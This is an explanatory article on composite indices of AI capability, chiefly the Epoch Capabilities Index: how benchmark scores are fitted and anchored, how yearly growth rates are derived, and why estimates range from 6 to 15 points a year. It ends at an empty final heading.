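# Growth rate of general AI capability as measured by composite indices

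## What a composite AI index is and how a growth rate is read from it

A composite AI index combines many test results, or many users' votes, into one score for each AI model. The best score rises as developers release stronger models, and people quote the yearly rise as the growth rate of general AI capability. The most commonly cited indices come from three organisations: Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI; Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models; and Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. Epoch AI, for example, puts the rise on its index at 14 points a year since September 2024. The meaning of a point, and whether 14 points is a large rise, depend on how the index turns raw results into scores.

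### Benchmarks and saturation

A composite index is built mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add the condition that a community of researchers must have adopted the benchmark as a shared way of comparing methods. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that benchmarks have a reputation for being cheap and quick, and that developers may run them throughout a model's development.

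A benchmark can distinguish between models only in the middle of its range, because bad and terrible models both score 0 percent, and very good and extremely good models both score 100. Epoch AI explains that models improve so quickly that they spend little time in between. In its data, GPT-4o solved 6 percent of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, in May 2024, and GPT-5 solved 91 percent in August 2025. Epoch AI says benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) says saturation can take only months.

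A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores by the statistical noise expected in that gap. They then converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (0.7 or more), and even among those less than two years old the share was 43 percent.

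Those counts, including "about half", are only a rough guide to how many benchmarks are saturated. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise in each benchmark's scores from the square root of its number of questions, which overstates the noise. If the first model scores 95 percent on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth scores 93, the index is 0.93 (very high saturation) with 20 "effective" questions, but 0.24 (low saturation) with all 400. In their own check, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same band after that change, although the order from most to least saturated hardly moved. The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so a benchmark can count as saturated when five models are bunched together at 30 percent.

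No single benchmark covers 2023 to 2026, but several together can if some models were tested on more than one of them. GPT-4o mini, a small model released in July 2024, solved 91 percent of GSM8K and 7 percent of OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 solved 91 percent of OTIS Mock AIME and 27 percent of FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. With overlaps like these, a statistician can put all three tests on one scale, along with models that were never given the same test.

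### Ways of combining results

The simplest composite index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25 percent. Anyone can check the total from the category scores. In a snapshot reproduced by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 had category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05, and the official total was 26.0. The company sets the weights by its own judgement, and a gain of ten percentage points on a given test adds the same amount to the index whether a model goes from 45 to 55 percent or from 89 to 99.

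The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an estimate of each model's hidden ability, based on its benchmark scores. Its developers assume that each benchmark has a difficulty and that a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve. The score is close to zero when the difficulty far exceeds the ability, 50 percent when the two are equal, and close to 100 percent when the ability far exceeds the difficulty. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The method is related to item response theory, which examiners use for school tests. Ho and colleagues first applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI says the index now includes 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI asks for a model's scores on at least four of them. Because abilities have no natural unit, Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and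 150 to GPT-5.

Arena does not use answer keys. A visitor types in a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site computes ratings from all the votes, using a statistical model similar to the one that ranks chess players. These ratings have no ceiling, so they cannot saturate as a percentage can. However, they measure preference, and people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout as well as its content. Arena corrects for style, which removes some of this effect.

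Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report that lists results test by test and does not combine them into a single score. According to the blog stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026), the 2026 edition reports a rise from 20 to 77.3 percent in one year on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and a rise from 15 percent in 2024 to 93 percent in 2026 for agents that solve cybersecurity problems. These separate results do not give an overall growth rate. The gains also cannot continue at the same pace, because Terminal-Bench scores rose by about 57 points in that year and have less than 23 points left to rise.

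### From scores to a yearly rate

The frontier is the highest score that any released model has reached by a given date. A record-setting model is one that raised the frontier when it was released. To calculate a growth rate, an analyst plots each record-setting model's score against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope of that line is the growth rate in points per year.

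Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year comes from 13 reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The series runs from o1-mini (12 September 2024), which scored 136.64, to Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026), which scored 162.48. Those two scores alone give a rise of 25.84 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year. A line fitted to all 13 models rises by about 14.2 points a year. The difference is small here, but a fitted line depends less on whether the first or last model happened to be a good one.

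The figure of 14 points a year has no meaning outside this scale. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150 and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, the same test results would have given a growth rate of 28 points a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that the absolute slope carries no information, but says that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress.

Even on one fixed scale, the analyst has choices to make, and they can matter more than the fitting:

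- **Which models count.** The same Epoch AI analysis fits a separate line to models without the long reasoning step, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and gets 6 points a year. GPT-4.5 counts as a record there with 137.63, although the reasoning model o1 had reached 142.67 ten weeks earlier. In a single list of all models it would not appear.
- **Which dates, and which curve.** In an earlier analysis Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a single line across both periods would describe neither of them well. The early years also offer few points to fit. GPT-4 held the lead for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has managed even four months. Nor does the curve have to be straight: Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight lines with other shapes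 by how well each predicted data that had played no part in the fit.
- **Which reasoning setting.** Many models can spend more or less effort on an answer. In one edition of Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stands at 138.07 in its plain setting and at 142.50 with an allowance of 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning. The gap of 4.4 points is worth nearly four months of progress at 14 points a year. An analyst who took the plain setting for old models and the strongest one for new models would manufacture some growth.

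### The same data, two growth rates

How an index combines scores also matters. In an invented example, three models come out a year apart, and each sets a record. All three are tested on two 100-question benchmarks, one easy and one hard.

| Model | Release | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average percentage | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 50% | 1% | 25.5 | −2.30 |
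| B | January 2025 | 90% | 2% | 46.0 | −0.85 |
| C | January 2026 | 99% | 10% | 54.5 | 1.20 |

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. A score of 90 percent means nine right answers for each wrong one, so its log-odds is the logarithm of 9, or 2.20. A score of 50 percent gives 0, and 10 percent gives −2.20. According to Ho and colleagues, the hidden ability in their model is the log-odds of the score when there is only one benchmark. The last column is therefore a crude stand-in for the ECI's method, and the column before it is a crude stand-in for a weighted average.

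Measured by average percentage, the frontier rises 20.5 points in the first year and 8.5 in the second, and the fitted line has a slope of 14.5 points a year. Measured by average log-odds, it rises 1.45 and then 2.05, with a slope of 1.75 a year. The two slopes can't be compared because their units differ, but the changes in pace can. Progress slowed by more than half on the percentage measure and sped up by about 40 percent on the log-odds measure.

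Most of the disagreement comes from the easy benchmark. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds only nine points, because only ten were left to gain. But Model C makes one mistake where Model B made ten, and on the log-odds scale that is a slightly bigger step (2.40) than going from 50 to 90 percent (2.20). Someone who cares about how many more tasks a model can do will prefer the percentages, while someone who cares about reliability has reason to prefer the log-odds, because a tenfold cut in errors matters a lot for reliability.

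One weakness of log-odds is that a few answers can change them a lot when scores are near 0 or 100 percent. On the hard benchmark, Model B beats Model A by a single question, and the log-odds average treats this as equal to a rise from 50 to 67 percent. Similarly, one wrong answer in the key can keep a perfect model at 99 percent. The toy calculation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Ho and colleagues fit their curve to the scores themselves, so a one-point difference near the floor affects the estimate much less. Still, if an index includes many scores near 0 or 100 percent, its growth rate depends partly on how those scores are treated.

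### Who uses the rates

Forecasters use the indices to argue about when AI might match humans in general. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode on that question, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), lists the ECI among its data. The indices are also used in safety work. According to Globaia, the laboratory Anthropic reports a trend on its own version of the ECI in a system card (the document on testing and safety that accompanies a model), and METR, which evaluates AI models, used that version in November 2026 to judge whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evidence for use by governments is more general. Akhtar and colleagues name policy and regulation among the things that benchmark scores inform. Buyers mostly want to know which model to pick, and Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for single professions, such as one for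 finance and accounting that gives 30 percent of its weight to multi-step office work. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and model laboratories, some of which have models on its leaderboard.

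## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated

To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI collects benchmark scores, drops models with too few informative scores, and fits the remaining scores together to get a capability for each model. It then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The method comes from the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind, whose own models are on the index, funded that paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. In November 2026, Epoch AI announced a new way of fitting the scores, which its *Methodology* described as follows on 1 December 2026.

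### The curve for each benchmark

One formula gives the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))
```

C_m is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, α_b (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, and e is the constant of about 2.718. If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. The slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. Each extra point of capability multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by e^(α_b), which is 1.08 for a slope of 0.08 and 1.23 for a slope of 0.21.

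Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

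The number of points in the last row is the difference between the log-odds of 20 percent and 80 percent (−1.39 and 1.39), which is 2.77, divided by the slope. At 14 points a year, the frontier would cross that range in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. A steep benchmark therefore separates similar models well, but only for a short time. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how much the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, models that can do one can soon do most of them, and the curve is steep.

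### Which scores count

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, and takes other scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. Its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they report both good and bad scores. Every score must lie between 0 and 1, which excludes ratings based on votes. Ho and colleagues also left out results from software built around a model for one benchmark. Such systems are rarely tested on other benchmarks, so one inflated score could distort the estimate of their capability.

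Epoch AI then raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any score above 0.999 to 0.999. It does this because it models the scatter of real scores around the curve with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 but excludes both end points. The standard deviation of the scatter is 2σ√(μ(1−μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's standard deviation at an expected score of 50 percent. For example, if σ is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90 percent and 2 points at 99 percent.

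A model enters the index only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores outside that range are less useful because they locate a model less precisely. By a rough calculation with σ at 10 percentage points, one ARC-AGI score near 50 percent locates a model to within about 2 ECI points (one standard deviation). The margin grows to about 3 points at 90 percent and nearly 10 at 99 percent, because the curve flattens faster than the scatter shrinks. On WeirdML, the margin is 5 points even in the middle of the range.

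A model used to qualify for the index with any four benchmark scores, but extreme scores no longer count towards the four. In Epoch AI's early published data, GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K and 1 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, and neither score would count under the new rule. A model that qualifies still keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

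Most models have scores on only a few of the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test and just over seven per model. The fit compares models with no test in common through other models that have scores on both models' tests. GPT-4o mini, for example, has scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, so it links models that have a score on only one of the two.

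Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50 percent on a hard one. A third model, released between them, scores 90 percent on the easy benchmark and 10 percent on the hard one. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The log-odds of 90 percent is 2.20, and dividing that by the slope puts the middle model 22 points above the old one. The same calculation on the hard benchmark puts the new model 22 points above the middle one, so the old and new models are 44 points apart.

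In practice the slopes are unknown too. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2, the new model would lead the middle one by only 11 points, and one linking model isn't enough to determine which slope is right. Estimating a slope requires several models that have taken the benchmark and whose capabilities are also known from other tests. Epoch AI therefore estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

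If only a few models link two groups of tests, an error in one linking model's score can shift the scores of a whole group of models. Suppose the middle model scored 93 percent on the easy benchmark because some of the questions were in its training data. Its lead over the old model grows from 22 to 26 points, and every model tested only on the hard benchmark also moves up by 4 points. The gaps among those newer models do not change, so a ranking of current models can look right while the measured growth since older models is wrong. With ten linking models of equal weight, the same error would move the group by less than half a point. With no linking models, the scores would not show how far apart the two groups are.

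When Ho and colleagues relaxed their requirement for overlap, most capability estimates hardly changed, but more models had implausibly high or low estimates. They also suspect that their fit exaggerated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on these benchmarks, so nearly all the scores were on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in difficulty changes the expected score very little.

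According to Hugo Bowne's online notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic's private version of the index is fitted to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Too few results connect the internal and public data for scores on the two indices to be directly comparable.

### Why the scale needs two anchors

Epoch AI has to choose the scale's zero point and unit by convention, because different choices fit the test results equally well. A model at 150 has an expected score of 59 percent on WeirdML, because 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) is 0.37. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every capability and difficulty, the difference would still be 4.6. If it doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, the product would still be 0.37. The expected score would be 59 percent in both cases.

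Ho and colleagues did this with one benchmark, a commonsense test called WinoGrande, to which they assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI now starts from a raw scale on which the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. It then converts each raw capability C into an ECI:

```
ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)
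```

The same conversion works for the capability values that Ho and colleagues published. They gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a value of 1.60, which converts to 125.0. Epoch AI scored that model at 126.2 in September 2026, after almost a year of new data. Epoch AI says it may change the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks.

Epoch AI converts each plausible set of raw capabilities to the ECI scale separately, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 each time. The two anchor scores therefore have no uncertainty, but uncertainty about the anchors' raw capabilities becomes uncertainty in the other models' scores. For example, suppose a third model has a raw capability of 3.00 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has one of 1.80. The third model's ECI is 160 if GPT-5's raw capability is 2.60, but 156.7 if it is 2.70.

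This effect grows with distance from the anchors, and the published intervals are consistent with that. In September 2026, the 90 percent interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (ECI 149.6), 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 (ECI 162.5), and 39 points wide for stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, a small 2023 model (ECI 54.3). A shortage of informative scores probably explains part of the width of that last interval.

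### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted the values to minimize the squared gaps between expected and actual scores. A penalty on large values kept the estimates from becoming extreme. The fit took a few seconds. They calculated error bars by shifting one model's capability until the total error had risen by 5 percent. The error bars indicate how tightly the scores constrain a model's estimated capability, but they don't give a probability.

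By 1 September 2026, Epoch AI was calculating its intervals by refitting the index to 500 randomly resampled versions of the data, called bootstrap samples. Some intervals were lopsided. For example, Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so its true score might have been about 3 points lower or 14 points higher. The growth rate of 14 points a year comes from the index at this stage.

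Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, the profile of the statistician who leads work on the index, dates the report on the switch to 4 November 2026. In that report, Emilia Álvarez and Barry introduce a Bayesian model, which they say gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit starts from priors, which state how plausible each value is before any scores come in. Epoch AI sets them on the raw scale:

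| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Capability of each model | Any value from −50 to 50, all equally plausible |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Any value from −50 to 50, all equally plausible |
| Slope of each benchmark | Log-normal, with median 1 and a spread that the fit learns (prior median 0.5) |
| Scatter σ of each benchmark | Log-normal, capped at 0.5, with a median and a spread that the fit learns (prior medians 0.1 and 0.5) |

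A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. With a spread of 0.5, about 90 percent of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical one. The benchmarks share this spread, so a benchmark with few scores gets a slope near the typical value unless those scores are strong evidence for a different one. The priors for capability and difficulty are so wide that the scores almost entirely determine those estimates.

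The computer then draws many complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and scatters, in proportion to how plausible each set is given the priors and the scores. Epoch AI runs four separate sequences of 1,000 draws each, checks that they agree, and takes more draws if they don't. A model's ECI is its average capability across the draws, and its 90 percent credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws.

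Because each draw contains every model, anyone with the draws can count how often one model scores higher than another. The published intervals alone aren't enough to work this out, because part of the uncertainty, such as doubt about the anchors, shifts both models' scores in the same direction. In September 2026, for example, the intervals for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) overlapped, but the overlap alone doesn't show that the two models were nearly tied.

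The switch from least squares to the Bayesian version also changed how much extreme scores matter. Least squares gave a gap between expected and actual score the same weight anywhere on the curve, while the Bayesian version gives it more weight near the ends, where Epoch AI expects little scatter. Suppose a model should score 99.9 percent on a benchmark but gets 95 because the answer key is wrong on one question in twenty. With σ at 10 percentage points, the expected scatter there is only 0.6 points, so the score is about eight standard deviations too low. To accommodate the faulty answer key, the fit has to lower the model's capability, flatten the benchmark's curve or increase its scatter.

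### One entry per model

Before the Bayesian switch, Epoch AI also stopped treating each reasoning setting as a separate entry. In the early data, GPT-5 had an ECI of 150.00 at medium effort, which was the anchor, and 149.63 at high effort, even though the high setting scored better on both OTIS Mock AIME (91 percent against 87) and FrontierMath (27 percent against 25). The difference must have come from other benchmarks, and the two settings may not have been tested on the same ones.

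By September 2026, Epoch AI's table had one entry per model, based on the model's best result on each benchmark. An entry can therefore combine scores from different settings. In the early data, for example, the small reasoning model o4-mini solved 19 percent of FrontierMath at medium effort and 17 percent at high effort, while its best OTIS Mock AIME score, 82 percent, came at high effort.

Combining a model's best results across reasoning settings makes the table easier to read and fills gaps in the data. But the best of several noisy results tends to be a little too high, and a model tested in five settings has more chances at a lucky score than an older model without adjustable reasoning, which is tested in one. The practice may therefore add slightly to the measured growth. It also changed an anchor, since GPT-5's 150 used to refer to its results at medium effort and now refers to its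 best results. The 20 points between the anchors may therefore represent a slightly different gap in ability than before.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula gives each model a single capability score, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

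The S-shaped curve is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which fit about as well, explaining 86.8 percent of the variation in scores compared with 86.4 percent for the S-curve. The choice still affects how much a gain near the top of a benchmark counts, just as the choice between percentages and log-odds did in the invented example. The formula also doesn't account for guessing. As Ho and colleagues point out, a model that guesses at random gets about 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options. Unless Epoch AI corrects for this when it normalises the scores, the index counts some lucky guesses as capability.

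The fit does not adjust scores for the possibility that developers train models to do well on well-known benchmarks. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. They estimated capabilities separately from nine such benchmarks and ten others, all created in 2024 or later. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 ECI points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result may be chance. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A three-point difference would be enough to change the order at the top of the ranking, where four models were within 1.5 points of each other in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

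Each benchmark also contributes one overall score per model, however many questions it has. Splitting MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence on the index without adding any questions. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use the answers to individual questions, as examiners do in item response theory, but many benchmarks do not publish them.

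Epoch AI does not use a model's release date, training compute, developer, speed or price in the fit. Nothing in the formula gives later models higher scores, so the rise of the frontier over time comes from the test results. Epoch AI keeps looking for benchmarks that leading models have not yet saturated, but a harder benchmark doesn't automatically raise or lower scores, because the fit also estimates its difficulty.

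## How fast the frontier rises on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Published growth rates for the ECI range from 6 to 15 points a year. Ho and colleagues, working before the index had its present scale, found that the frontier rose by about 0.6 raw units a year. That is about 14 ECI points, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the ECI. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. In its data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI separated models by type instead of by date and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

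The analyses disagree mostly because they start at different points and treat the arrival of reasoning models differently.

### Record scores since GPT-4

In the September 2026 data, 18 models from GPT-4 onwards set a record on release. The table gives twelve of them.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
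| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | anchor |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
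| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The frontier hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points after 50 weeks, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The frontier rose 3.5 points in the next 16 weeks. Then o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 weeks after that model's release. The pace has been very even since, at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

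No model broke the record between 9 June and 1 September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6) came close. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise ranks that model no higher overall than Claude Fable 5. By 1 September, Epoch AI's fitted line had reached 165.2, nearly 3 points above the best model.

In November the frontier moved above the September line. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gave an ECI of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for the runner-up, Gemini 4 Carbon. The September line reaches about 168 in mid-November, so Claude Fable 5.2 was about 5 points, or four and a half months, ahead of it. Part of that lead may be an artefact, because Epoch AI announced its Bayesian fit early in November, so the 173.4 and the September line probably come from different calculations. The score is still within the 90 percent range that Epoch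 AI's trend gave for a new record at that date, though close to the top.

### Why the estimates differ

The rate of 8 points a year before April 2024 averages a fast stretch and a nearly flat one. Epoch AI's December 2025 data go back to late 2021, when Google's GLaM scored 109.0. On the central estimates, the frontier rose at about 13 points a year over the fifteen months from GLaM to GPT-4 (125.8 in that edition), nearly as fast as it has risen since April 2024. It then rose only 1.5 points in the 13 months to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (127.3), which brings the average for the whole period to 7.9 points a year. The early scores are poor evidence, though, because the 90 percent interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116.

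The September 2026 analysis leaves out models from before 2023, which excludes a period of fast growth but keeps the flat period that followed. It tracks non-reasoning models until February 2025. These models gained almost nothing in the first year and 11 points in the second, so the fitted slope of 6.4 points a year describes neither year well.

GPT-4 has a large effect on that line because it is the earliest of the ten models by nearly a year. A line through the other nine rises by 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models have progressed about 1.3 times as fast as that, whereas Epoch AI's two lines give a ratio of 2.2. Excluding GPT-4 isn't clearly right, since it was the best model for almost a year, and a line that starts in February 2024 starts at the end of a lull. But the figure of "6 points a year" for the normal pace before reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, whose own score could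 plausibly be 5 points lower or 4 points higher.

The difference between the recent rates, 15 and 14 points a year, has more to do with the jump in September 2024. When o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above its line for other models. Fitting two lines treats those points as a one-off gain, whereas fitting a single line from April 2024 onwards includes them in the slope. In the September 2026 data, the frontier rose 16.1 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Fable 5, but 14.9 points a year from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

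A model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it, because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly and new results for one model can shift the scores of others. In the December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Flash (152.9) was ahead of GPT-5.2 (152.0). By September 2026 the order had reversed, with GPT-5.2 at 153.3 and Gemini 3 Flash at 151.7. Epoch AI used an earlier edition of the scores to work out how long each leader had held the top place. In that edition Claude Fable 5 wasn't a record, because its 161.0 was just below GPT-5.5 Pro's score. A later revision raised it by 1.5 points, which adds almost a point a year to the rise from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

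The raw-scale estimate from Ho and colleagues, 0.6 units a year, needs similar care. Their scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 2.4 years apart, differ by 1.05 units, which is 0.44 units or about 10 ECI points a year. This doesn't contradict their estimate, because a fitted line need not pass through those two models. But it suggests that the match with Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year is partly a coincidence of dates and rounding.

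### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

All these comparisons assume that straight lines, with or without a break, are the right curves to fit. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI tested that assumption on four measures of capability:

- **The ECI**, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- **METR's 50 percent time horizon**, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.
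- **A mathematics index**, which Epoch AI built from models' answers to individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. It used item response theory and set the same two anchors as on the ECI.
- **A WeirdML index**, which it built in a similar way after correcting for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is out of reach.

It fitted eight curves to each of these. In the formulas, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

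| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | A possible jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a trend with one break that the software picks | A constant rate that may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
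| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits known data better, even if it predicts worse, so Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this through the rest of the data. The main criterion was the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily, over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI chose the six-month window beforehand, as long enough to test a real forecast but short enough for the limited history available.

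Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it was, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis on four versions of the data. The first included only record-setting models, and the second only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third repeated each record score daily until a new record was set, and the fourth drew a straight line between records. The broad conclusions held in all four.

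Epoch AI also removed single observations, or blocks covering 10 percent of the days, and checked whether the ranking of curves changed. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the evidence for acceleration was strong, and fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. These curves lead to very different forecasts. If the ECI follows two straight lines, the frontier will keep rising at about 14 points a year until something changes, whereas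 if it follows a quadratic, the frontier will rise by more points each year.

The estimated size of the acceleration also depends on the curve used. Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis reported a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. An analysis a few months later, which used separate lines, found a much larger increase of two- to threefold.

WeirdML was the exception, in that a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's rules may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and developers have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on work under those limits. The data may also be too thin to reveal a real change of pace, since they cover only about a year before the first reasoning models.

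The three positive results should count as less than three independent confirmations. The ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch AI also chose the reasoning split in 2026, when it was already widely known that reasoning models had been important, and testing the split on later data can't fully correct for the fact that those same data suggested it. The first ECI windows ended before September 2024 and contained no reasoning models from which to estimate a second line.

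Epoch AI's main reservation is that the acceleration may not be general. The three measures that sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. The split also does not isolate reasoning as the cause, because developers began to use more computing power per answer, and more reinforcement learning late in training, within the same few months.

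### What 14 points do to a benchmark score

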